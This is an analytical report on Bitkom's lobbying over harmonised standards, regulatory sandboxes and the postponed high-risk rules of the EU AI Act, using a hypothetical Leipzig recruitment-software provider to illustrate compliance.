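# Bitkom on harmonised standards and regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

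## Who Bitkom is, and what standards and sandboxes do in the AI Act

Bitkom, founded in 1999 and based in Berlin, is Germany's main trade association for the digital industry. It represents companies that sell software, telecommunications, devices and online services. It lobbies on laws including the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since the drafting stage, Bitkom has worked on the Act's technical standards and regulatory sandboxes. The standards translate the Act's strictest requirements into engineering practice. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it.

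Bitkom has more than 2,300 member companies, according to its *About us*, including over 1,000 small and medium-sized firms, more than 700 startups and "virtually all global players". Pawelczyk (2026), Bitkom's officer for AI and cloud policy, gave the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, a breakdown of members by headquarters in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*: 82% in Germany, 8% elsewhere in Europe, 7% in the United States and 3% in the rest of the world. These are shares of companies, not of turnover or membership fees, so we can infer little from them about how much influence the large American suppliers have inside the association.

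According to its entry in the German lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), Bitkom spent just over €5.15 million on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 24 full-time staff for it. The entry names 256 people who lobby for Bitkom, so most of them presumably spend only part of their time on it. The spending covers 222 legislative projects, on subjects ranging from 6G networks to school funding, and the entry gives no separate figure for the AI Act. The register covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, not of the EU institutions that wrote the Act.

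At least two of the 222 projects deal with the AI Act directly. In March 2024, Bitkom sent the Chancellery and three ministries a paper on the German law that puts the Act into effect (Lobbyregister, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act*, 2025). In June 2025, it sent members of the Bundestag 19 pages on changes to the Act itself (Lobbyregister, *Anpassung des AI Acts*, 2026). More than 100 internal committees prepare such papers, and the one responsible for AI is the working group AK Artificial Intelligence.

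### Two kinds of high-risk system

The AI Act bans a few practices and imposes few or no duties on most AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product.

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Suppose a company in Leipzig sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The software is high-risk because employers use it to decide whom to interview. The company is its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name. Most of the obligations fall on providers. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal data normally counts as profiling.

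Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. One example is an AI component that stops an infusion pump from giving a dangerous dose. An AI assistant that only guides nurses through the pump's menus would not qualify, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that user assistance alone is not a safety function.

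The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Under either annex, the provider must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, keep logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. The Leipzig company can carry this out without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

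It is hard to know what would comply with the Act. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, observe that the Act prescribes results and processes, not designs. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how many CVs from older applicants the Leipzig company needs, or which test would show that its data meet the requirement.

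### How a harmonised standard takes effect

Harmonised standards exist to fill that gap. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive), that spells out how to meet a legal requirement. EU product law has long worked this way. The Bundesnetzagentur, in *AI standardisation*, describes the division of labour: legislators set the protection goals, and the standards organisations work out the technical detail. (The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's network regulator, and the government's bill of 2026 made it the central authority for the AI Act.)

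The process starts with a request from the Commission, which lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. The Commission issued the request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, in May 2023, more than a year before the law entered into force. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* lists ten subjects for the standards. Eight match the requirements above, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the other two are the provider's quality management system and the conformity assessment.

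JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to its presentation to national governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's experts come from more than 20 countries and from large and small businesses, research, consumer groups and other NGOs. They join through their national standards bodies. In Germany these are DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE, which run a national committee that mirrors the European one. Commission officials attend the meetings and flag problems but do not write the text. The experts have to reach consensus, which is slow, and JTC 21 has missed its deadlines.

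Drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Each standard also has an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check whether the matches are correct.

Once a draft is mature enough, it goes to public enquiry, which the national standards bodies run and where any interested party may comment. These bodies later vote formally on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish the adopted standard. The first AI Act standard to be published, in October 2026, covers quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

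A standard published by the standards bodies has legal effect only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act, found it satisfactory and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume a system that follows it meets the matching requirement of the Act. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show where it falls short. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority with good enough evidence can overturn it.

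Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on data quality. The Leipzig company follows its clauses on where training CVs come from and how to check them for bias, records the results in the prescribed form, and points to Annex Z for the link to the law. Without the standard, it would have to devise its own method, choose its own measure of representativeness and be ready to defend both. If the Commission has cited the standard on data but not the one on human oversight, the company gets the benefit only for data. Even a cited standard will probably leave some judgement to the company. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can define methods of measurement but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, so the company may still have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

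Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may show compliance in other ways, such as with its own test methods or an international standard, as long as the authority finds the evidence convincing. However, an international certificate is not enough on its own. The European Commission considers the aims of ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI within an organisation, too different from the Act's requirements on quality management, and asked for a new European standard instead. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which also carry the presumption of conformity.

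Some product laws listed in Annex I let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. The recitals to the EU's amendment confirm that this option stays open for products that contain high-risk AI. But a manufacturer can hardly use this option until the standards for the AI part exist.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

A standard is most useful to a provider that knows what it is building and wants to prove that it complies. A sandbox is for an earlier stage, when the design can still change and the legal questions are open. Sandboxes come from financial regulation. The Bundesnetzagentur, in *Fostering innovation*, traces them to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened one of the first in November 2015 for financial technology startups.

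Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to run at least one national AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, a year later than originally set, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*. To enter a sandbox, a company first agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority, covering the aims, conditions, methods and timetable of the work. The Leipzig company might agree to spend eight months finding out whether its software ranks women or older applicants below equally qualified competitors, and what to do about it.

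During those months the authority supervises the work and advises on how to meet the Act's requirements. CVs contain personal data, so the data protection authority also has to take part. If the software turns out to disadvantage women systematically and no remedy works, the supervising authority may suspend or permanently end the testing. At the end the company receives an exit report on what it did and learned, which it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

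Sandboxes give companies limited legal protection. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the official guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The company must still meet the Act's requirements and remains subject to civil liability, so a job applicant harmed by the experiment can still claim damages from it.

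Real-world testing is narrower. It means trying out a system for a limited time, for its intended purpose and outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Leipzig company would run its software on live job applications at an actual employer. Supplying the software to a customer for use would ordinarily count as putting it into service, so the company would first have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. A test that satisfies the Act's conditions does not count as putting the software into service, so the company can learn from real applicants before its conformity assessment is complete.

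Article 60 sets the conditions for tests outside a sandbox. The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the company must also register the test in an EU database and be established in the EU or have a legal representative there. The test may last up to six months, and the company may extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority first.

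People must give free and informed consent before a company tests its system on them, according to Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024). They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to disregard or reverse whatever the system recommends. A job applicant who fears losing the job by refusing has hardly consented freely, so an employer testing recruitment software would presumably have to offer a way to apply without it.

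The two instruments differ mainly in the authority's role. In a sandbox, the authority works with the company over months and advises it on how to comply. Under Article 60, it approves a plan and checks that the company follows it, but has no duty to advise and does not promise to refrain from fines. Sandboxes are open to innovative AI systems in general and have no fixed maximum length, whereas Article 60 covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III and, since the 2026 amendment, those in Section A of Annex I.

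A sandbox may also include real-world testing, in which case the testing plan becomes part of the sandbox plan. The Leipzig company could spend its first months in the sandbox working with old CVs, then move on to live applications at one employer under the same plan. It would still have to complete the conformity assessment before its first sale.

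## Bitkom's case on why the standards are late and how to write them

Harmonised standards would make that conformity assessment much easier, and Bitkom wanted them early. The Commission drafted its request to the standards organisations while the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act. In its reply, Bitkom welcomed the early start and hoped it would help get the standards ready for citation in time. But it objected that the Commission had left out ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which EU law recognises as a standards organisation alongside CEN and CENELEC. Bitkom expected the omission to have "very negative consequences" for a major part of European industry. The final request of May 2023 still went only to CEN and CENELEC.

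### Five complaints and four proposals

By December 2024, Bitkom was warning that the standards might appear just before the high-risk rules took effect, or even afterwards (*Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements*, 2024). Companies need a long time to develop a product and the procedures for checking it, so they cannot design for a standard that arrives at the last minute. If the Leipzig company builds its own test for bias and the standard then prescribes a different one, it would have to redo the test and perhaps the software. In the worst case, Bitkom wrote, companies might not start developing AI systems for an extended period. Most of the companies affected had no seat in JTC 21 and could not see the drafts, so they were working without guidance.

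Bitkom blamed the delay partly on how JTC 21 had set up its work, with many projects and too little coordination between them. It also saw a risk that standards meant for every industry would be too detailed. Carmakers, medical device makers and IT firms tolerate different rates of error, and some sectors already have their own standards for risk or quality management. Bitkom therefore wanted more general standards, with the same definitions and structure across all ten subjects. It also wanted JTC 21 to adopt existing standards from ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, before writing new ones.

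Bitkom welcomed the Commission's early involvement, but complained that officials without a technical background were influencing technical discussions. It said this made some experts reluctant to speak their minds, which slowed the work.

In May 2025, Bitkom turned these complaints into four proposals in *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("creating competitive AI Act standards"). One was to postpone the high-risk rules by at least 24 months. The other three concern the standards themselves:

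- **Use existing industry practice wherever possible.** Bitkom objected to "homegrown European standards" and named international ones to build on: ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management. In each pair, the first is general and the second is specific to AI.
- **Base conformity assessment entirely on CASCO documents.** CASCO is the ISO committee that writes the rules for testing laboratories, inspectors and certification bodies. Bitkom wanted the AI Act's checks to be consistent with procedures that assessors already use.
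- **Cut the number of projects significantly.** JTC 21 should keep only what the Act strictly requires.

Bitkom pointed out that 1.25 million sites worldwide already hold an ISO 9001 certificate. A certified company has procedures for controlling documents, handling complaints and correcting faults. Bitkom wanted JTC 21 to write technical requirements that fit into the company's quality management system, so that it would not have to build a second one for AI.

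Two months later, Bitkom turned to European standardisation as a whole, because the Commission was preparing to revise the regulation that governs it. In *Ensuring a Strong, Future-Proof European Standardisation System* (2025), Bitkom asked the Commission to give clear feedback throughout the drafting and to accept deadlines for its own steps, such as checking Annex Z. It also asked for enough time to write standards in new fields like AI, which have few standards and few established networks of experts. Bitkom strongly opposed letting the Commission write standards in-house. It argued that the fastest remedy would be to pass fewer new laws, so that experts could spend more time on fewer standards.

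### What happened to the deadlines

Bitkom was right that the standards would be late. JTC 21 missed the request's first deadline, April 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC said they would not finish until 2026, Kroet reported for Euronews in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. When the Commission updated the request in June, it still extended the deadline only to August 2025, which JTC 21 also missed.

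In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a faster procedure, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the national bodies skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so the first version may be published with faults already pointed out. The two organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary.

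EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard published. It seems not to have used the shortcut, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. European Parliament Research dates its publication to October 2026, but *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July, and that date is more reliable because it comes from the publishers, CEN and CENELEC. Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have taken effect three days after the announcement, with only this standard available. The others were still in development in late October.

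EN 18286 probably does not carry a presumption of conformity yet. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission starts reviewing a standard for citation in the Official Journal only after the standard is published. As of February 2026 it had not cited any standard for the AI Act, and the Parliament's October overview mentions no citation.

### Why the work took so long

Bitkom's forecast could be right even if its explanation for the delay was wrong. A factsheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, gives some support to its view that JTC 21 took on too much. In 2026, according to the factsheet, the committee had 18 documents published and 35 in development. These include reports and other work outside the Commission's request. Two of the published documents, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable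 AI, fall outside the ten subjects. But we don't know whether the people who wrote them would otherwise have worked on the overdue standards.

The European Commission also found faults in the drafts when about a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025. The officials found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. The Commission described the review a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. These findings overlap with Bitkom's complaint about inconsistency.

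The standards should not necessarily be more general. The Commission does not specify whether the drafts had too much detail or too little, but its checklist for reviewers favours precision. A standard has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests have to be reproducible. JTC 21 could perhaps write a general standard faster, but the Commission might refuse to cite it. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that if the link between a standard's clauses and the law is vague, the presumption of conformity becomes weaker and companies face a higher risk of litigation.

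Others attribute the delay to the subject itself. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, notes that the Commission asked for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. JTC 21 is also unusually large and diverse, which makes consensus harder to reach. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. This makes it difficult to define a test that two laboratories can run with similar results. Cutting the number of projects would free up experts, but it would not make such a test easier to write.

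The timetable was probably unrealistic too. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to revise the standardisation rules aimed to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The AI Act request had allowed less than two years. EN 18286 came a little over three years after the request, which is quick by this measure. Late standards are also not unusual. Smith mentions a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade. This fits Bitkom's July 2025 plea for more drafting time better than its earlier complaint about slow progress.

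### What the ISO standards leave out

Bitkom's main remedy is to build on ISO standards, but ISO 31000 and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

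Suppose the Leipzig company's software wrongly rejects several hundred older applicants a year, few of whom ever find out. Under ISO 31000, the company would consider risks to its business, such as a lawsuit, a lost customer or bad press. It could follow the standard conscientiously and still decide that the risk is small. The AI Act requires it to start from the harm to the applicants, whether or not they sue.

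The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly on this point, finding "foundational differences" between the ISO standard's concept of risk and the Act's. JTC 21 reached a similar conclusion about risk management. It declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, one of them on risk, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024).

JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. DIN's project page for *AI Risk Management* states that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

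This is a good argument against letting an ISO certificate stand in for compliance, but a weaker one against Bitkom's more modest idea of fitting the new requirements into systems that companies already run. The Leipzig company could keep its ISO 9001 procedures for documents and complaints, and add an analysis of harm to applicants. Bisconti and Galisai similarly recommend that European standards import or reference global clauses where possible, and be precise where EU law imposes duties that have no global counterpart. On this approach, JTC 21 could probably borrow a good deal for quality management, but much less for fundamental rights. The objection is also weaker against the CASCO documents, which cover how assessors work, not what an AI system has to achieve.

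The draft on risk management also partly addresses Bitkom's worry about rigid rules for all industries. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but does not fix the acceptable level. A carmaker and a recruitment software company could both follow it while tolerating very different error rates.

### Who should write the standards

Bitkom wants the people who develop AI systems to lead the drafting of standards. In *Practical Proposals for European ICT Standardisation* (December 2025), it argued that groups representing society are already well represented where their contributions are relevant. It sees a shortage of technical experts, sometimes even in large companies, as the more pressing problem. It therefore opposes minimum shares for particular groups, which it expects would slow the work.

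By contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Its argument relies on the EU Court of Justice's ruling that harmonised standards are part of EU law. If JTC 21 decides how to test recruitment software for bias, it helps decide how well the law protects applicants, and a company that sells such software has an interest in an easy test. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and introduce rules on balanced membership like those for its own expert groups.

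There is little evidence about who sits in JTC 21. The committee sent its experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and according to the Commission, more than half of them are from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independents. On these figures, company representatives would be a minority. But the Commission gives no response rate, and some of the "independents" may be consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts. Outsiders can't check the figures, because even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

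The Commission largely agrees with Bitkom on the role of industry. It argues that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. The rules for its expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out any company that provides AI systems. The Commission also points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

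The Commission and Bitkom disagree more about the Commission's own officials. Seven of them follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, including five from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The Commission says their early warnings save it from having to reject a standard at the end. Bitkom's charge that experts keep quiet because of the officials is hard to judge, since Bitkom gives no example and the Commission's reply does not address it.

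Bitkom wants officials to stay involved in writing the standards. In December 2025 it proposed that the Commission send its own technical experts, for example from its Joint Research Centre, to draft standards alongside companies. German authorities such as the Bundesnetzagentur already take part in standards work this way.

### Agreement on closed drafts

Bitkom and Corporate Europe Observatory both think JTC 21 should be more open. Bitkom wants the standards organisations to make drafts accessible to everyone from the beginning and to name the companies in each working group, so that companies can prepare for a standard and notice when nobody from their sector is involved. Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to publish working documents and minutes so that the public knows who shapes rules with legal force. It also wants to know the affiliations of individual experts, not just which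 companies take part.

The main obstacle is the standards organisations' own rules. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders, who normally first see a draft at the public enquiry. Their code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended. The Commission has defended this confidentiality, arguing that drafts have no legal effect before citation and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. But it did not decide whether the same applies to minutes, agendas and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

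Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards organisations more transparent. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would set new transparency requirements for these organisations, but the Parliament and the Council must adopt it first.

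## The argument for postponing the high-risk rules

Because the standards were going to be late, Bitkom wanted the high-risk rules to start later too. It asked for a delay of at least 24 months in May 2025 and gave its reasons a month later in *AI Act Simplification* (2025). It repeated the demand that July in *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025), and again in its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), published in February 2026. The argument has four premises:

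1. The standards will not all be finished before December 2026.
2. Companies often need at least 12 months to comply with a single standard.
3. The high-risk rules involve up to 35 standards, some of which refer to each other.
4. Following the standards is the safest and easiest way to comply, especially for small companies with few legal staff.

Bitkom concluded that the rules should start at least 24 months later than planned, which meant August 2028 for Annex III systems and August 2029 for Annex I systems. It also wanted to delay fines by 24 months, which adds little because authorities can't fine a company for breaking a rule that doesn't apply yet. Bitkom's request for guidance that would give companies acting in good faith time to correct mistakes before any penalty would have been a more substantial concession.

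### Where the 24 months come from

Events have supported the first premise, that the standards would be late. In June 2025, Bitkom cited internal estimates from JTC 21, the European committee drafting them, that the first standards might not be ready before mid-2026 and the full set not before December. By late October 2026, only the quality management standard had been published.

The 12-month figure comes from *European AI Standards*, a 2025 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 AI providers. No harmonised standard for the AI Act existed at the time, so the figure can only be an estimate based on experience with other rules. Companies that would have to pay for compliance also have a reason to estimate high. The study has ties to another industry association, the KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies and had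 Kilian on its board. The estimate may still be right, but it isn't independent evidence for the industry's position.

It is less clear how long companies need for all 35 standards. They would not need a year for each in turn, because the standards overlap and a company can work on several at once. Bitkom infers only that companies need "a significantly longer" period, and does not show how it arrives at 24 months.

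The case for a 24-month postponement is much weaker for Annex I products than for Annex III systems. Suppose all the standards had been ready in December 2026 and the Leipzig company needed 12 months to implement them. It would finish in December 2027, 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems. On the same schedule, a maker of Annex I products would finish only four months after its original date, because the Act had already given it an extra year. The rest of the 24 months has to be justified by the number of standards or by a margin for further delays.

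Bitkom also relies on its own surveys. The February paper reports that 93% of German companies affected by the AI Act rate the effort of implementing it as rather high or very high, that 56% of German companies see more disadvantages than advantages in the Act, and that 46% want it reformed. It gives no sample sizes for these figures. The results show that companies find the Act burdensome, but not that a delay would reduce the burden. A company could expect a lot of work and still finish on time, and one that wants reform might want a later date, fewer duties or clearer guidance.

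Other German associations made similar demands. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, BDI, the Federation of German Industries, went further than Bitkom and asked the Commission to postpone or ease digital rules until 36 months after standards are available. The internet industry association eco, in its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), called the longer deadlines a positive but insufficient step.

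### Fixed dates and a faster procedure

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules for Annex III systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and the rules for Annex I systems 12 months after. If the tools were still unavailable, the rules would apply anyway from December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

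Bitkom had argued that the rules should wait for the standards, but it asked for fixed dates instead of this trigger. Under the proposal, a company might have had at most six months to implement standards when it expected the work to take a year, and it could not have known in advance when the Commission would start that period. The latest possible dates also fell short of the 24 months Bitkom wanted.

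Bitkom also worried that the proposal would not become law in time. EU legislation took 20 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and the AI Act itself took 39. With about seven months left before August 2026, Bitkom wanted lawmakers to split off the two points that changed the dates, pass them under the Parliament's urgent procedure, and then negotiate the rest at a normal pace. DIGITALEUROPE, the industry's European association, made a similar request in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026). In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli also thought the Commission could have changed the dates separately, perhaps within a couple of months.

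Lawmakers kept the package together and reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law's official date is 8 July, when the European Union records it as signed, but sources give different adoption dates because they count different steps. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

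Bitkom expected the negotiations to take longer than the eight months they took, but it was right that companies would have little time to plan. In April 2026, the Leipzig company still didn't know whether it had to comply by August.

The final text has fixed dates and no trigger:

| | Original date | Bitkom's demand | Commission's proposal | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 or later | 6 months after the tools are ready, December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
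| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 or later | 12 months after the tools are ready, August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Companies got a delay of 16 months for the Annex III rules and 12 months for the Annex I rules. The new start dates are the latest the Commission's proposal allowed, so dropping the trigger mainly ruled out an earlier start.

The standard on quality management was announced on 30 July 2026, which leaves providers of Annex III systems about 16 months and makers of Annex I products about 24. Companies are likely to have less time for the unfinished standards. If these had all appeared at the start of December 2026, the Leipzig company would have had exactly the 12 months that Bitkom considers the minimum for one standard. If they appear in June 2027, it will have six months, no more than under the trigger.

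Others also pushed for a delay, so the outcome does not prove Bitkom's influence. Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism in June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause a month later. The European Union justifies the new dates in the recitals by citing the late standards and guidance, but also the late appointment of national authorities.

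### Whether companies need the standards

Caroli considers the national authorities the bigger problem, because the Act can't function without someone to enforce it, whereas the standards are voluntary. On this view, late standards make the Act harder to follow but don't prevent it from applying.

Bitkom grants in a footnote to its June 2025 paper that companies may use other methods when standards are missing, and its February paper calls the standards voluntary. So its argument for a delay is about cost and risk. Without a standard, the Leipzig company would have to pay for legal and technical advice itself, and might have to redo its test for bias later. A large supplier can afford this more easily, so the argument supports a delay for small companies more clearly than for the whole industry.

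The standards matter more for some products, such as toys with high-risk AI. Under the amended Article 43, a toy maker can skip the outside assessor only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. If even one standard is missing, the maker could have to pay for an outside assessment, though it could still comply with the Act.

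### Why Bitkom wants to delete the fallback

Common specifications could fill this gap, but in June 2025 Bitkom asked lawmakers to delete Article 41, which lets the Commission adopt them. It argued that merely having this option in the law discourages companies from investing in standards work, and that the Commission's specifications would reflect neither technological change nor what is feasible in practice.

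In arguing for postponement, Bitkom says that companies need a presumption of conformity and can't wait indefinitely for it. But it would abolish common specifications, the only technical rules in the Act besides harmonised standards that can provide one. In the same footnote, Bitkom concedes that proving compliance by other means can be more burdensome than following common specifications. It wants to fix the standardisation process instead, which would not help a company that has to comply before then.

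The worry about incentives may have some merit, since companies pay for their experts' time and might send fewer of them if they expected the Commission to overrule the result. But the threat of common specifications could equally encourage experts to finish sooner, and Bitkom offers no evidence either way. Its position makes more sense if it cares more about keeping industry in charge of the drafting than about avoiding a longer wait.

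In its December 2025 paper on ICT standardisation, Bitkom proposed interim deliverables that companies could use while work on the full standards continues. An interim document on data quality would give the Leipzig company a rough idea of what to expect and reduce the risk of building the wrong test. But under the current Act it would not carry a presumption of conformity, so the company would still lack the legal protection that Bitkom considers important.

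Lawmakers left Article 41 unchanged. Its fallback, common specifications, has become more useful because the new dates no longer depend on the standards. If the standard on human oversight is still missing in December 2027, the rules will apply anyway, and common specifications may be the only way for companies to get the presumption of conformity.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

A delay helps companies, but people affected by high-risk systems have to wait longer for the Act's protection. When the Commission published its proposal, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge (quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025)). Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply during the delay, but that person would usually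 have to find out about the bias and complain. The AI Act's high-risk rules require the provider to look for bias before selling the system.

The effect can outlast the delay, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start. If the Leipzig company sells the first copy of its software in November 2027, Article 111 allows it to go on selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Each month of postponement therefore exempts more systems. Software changes often, so many will probably lose the exemption, though much depends on what counts as a significant change.

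Bitkom welcomed the clarification that this exemption covers all units of the same type and model, and wanted it in the article instead of a recital. In the same February paper, Bitkom called for deleting Article 27, which requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. It considered this a duplicate of the impact assessment under data protection law. Lawmakers kept the duty but let users refer to the assessment they have already done. These requests suggest that Bitkom's case was not only about timing, since it also wanted to remove some of the protections permanently.

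In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simpler implementation, but not at the expense of fundamental rights (EDPB 2026). According to Pingen in the legal journal *eucrim*, they acknowledged the practical difficulties but were concerned that a delay could weaken protection while AI develops quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

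The Commission proposed a six-month grace period for the transparency rule on marking AI-generated content, limited to systems already on the market. Bitkom asked for 12 months and wanted to include new systems and the businesses that use them. Lawmakers shortened the period to four months, until 2 December 2026, and kept it for providers of existing systems only.

Another objection is that postponement rewards slow drafting. Companies that will have to follow the rules also send experts to JTC 21, so they might gain from delaying the standards. The Commission's trigger would have made this worse, because each month of delay in the standards could have postponed the rules by a month, up to the final date. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, which is a good argument for Bitkom's version. There is also no evidence that anyone has stalled on purpose, and companies that want a presumption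 of conformity lose out when standards are late. But lawmakers have now moved the dates once, so they may find it harder to convince companies that they won't do so again.

Bitkom's main answer to its critics is that extra time leads to better standards and more effective compliance. This is plausible for the Leipzig company, which will probably test for bias more reliably with a good standard than with a method it devised in a hurry. But the argument depends on JTC 21 finishing the standards early enough for companies to use them.

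### Extra time and the product rules

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that extra time will help. She argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act's problems lie in its design, and that a provider without a standard today may still lack one at the new deadline. Standards written to cover healthcare, policing and education alike may be of little use in any of them. A delay also prolongs companies' uncertainty, which favours those with enough lawyers and money to cope. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, also argues that a delay won't fix rules that are too complicated.

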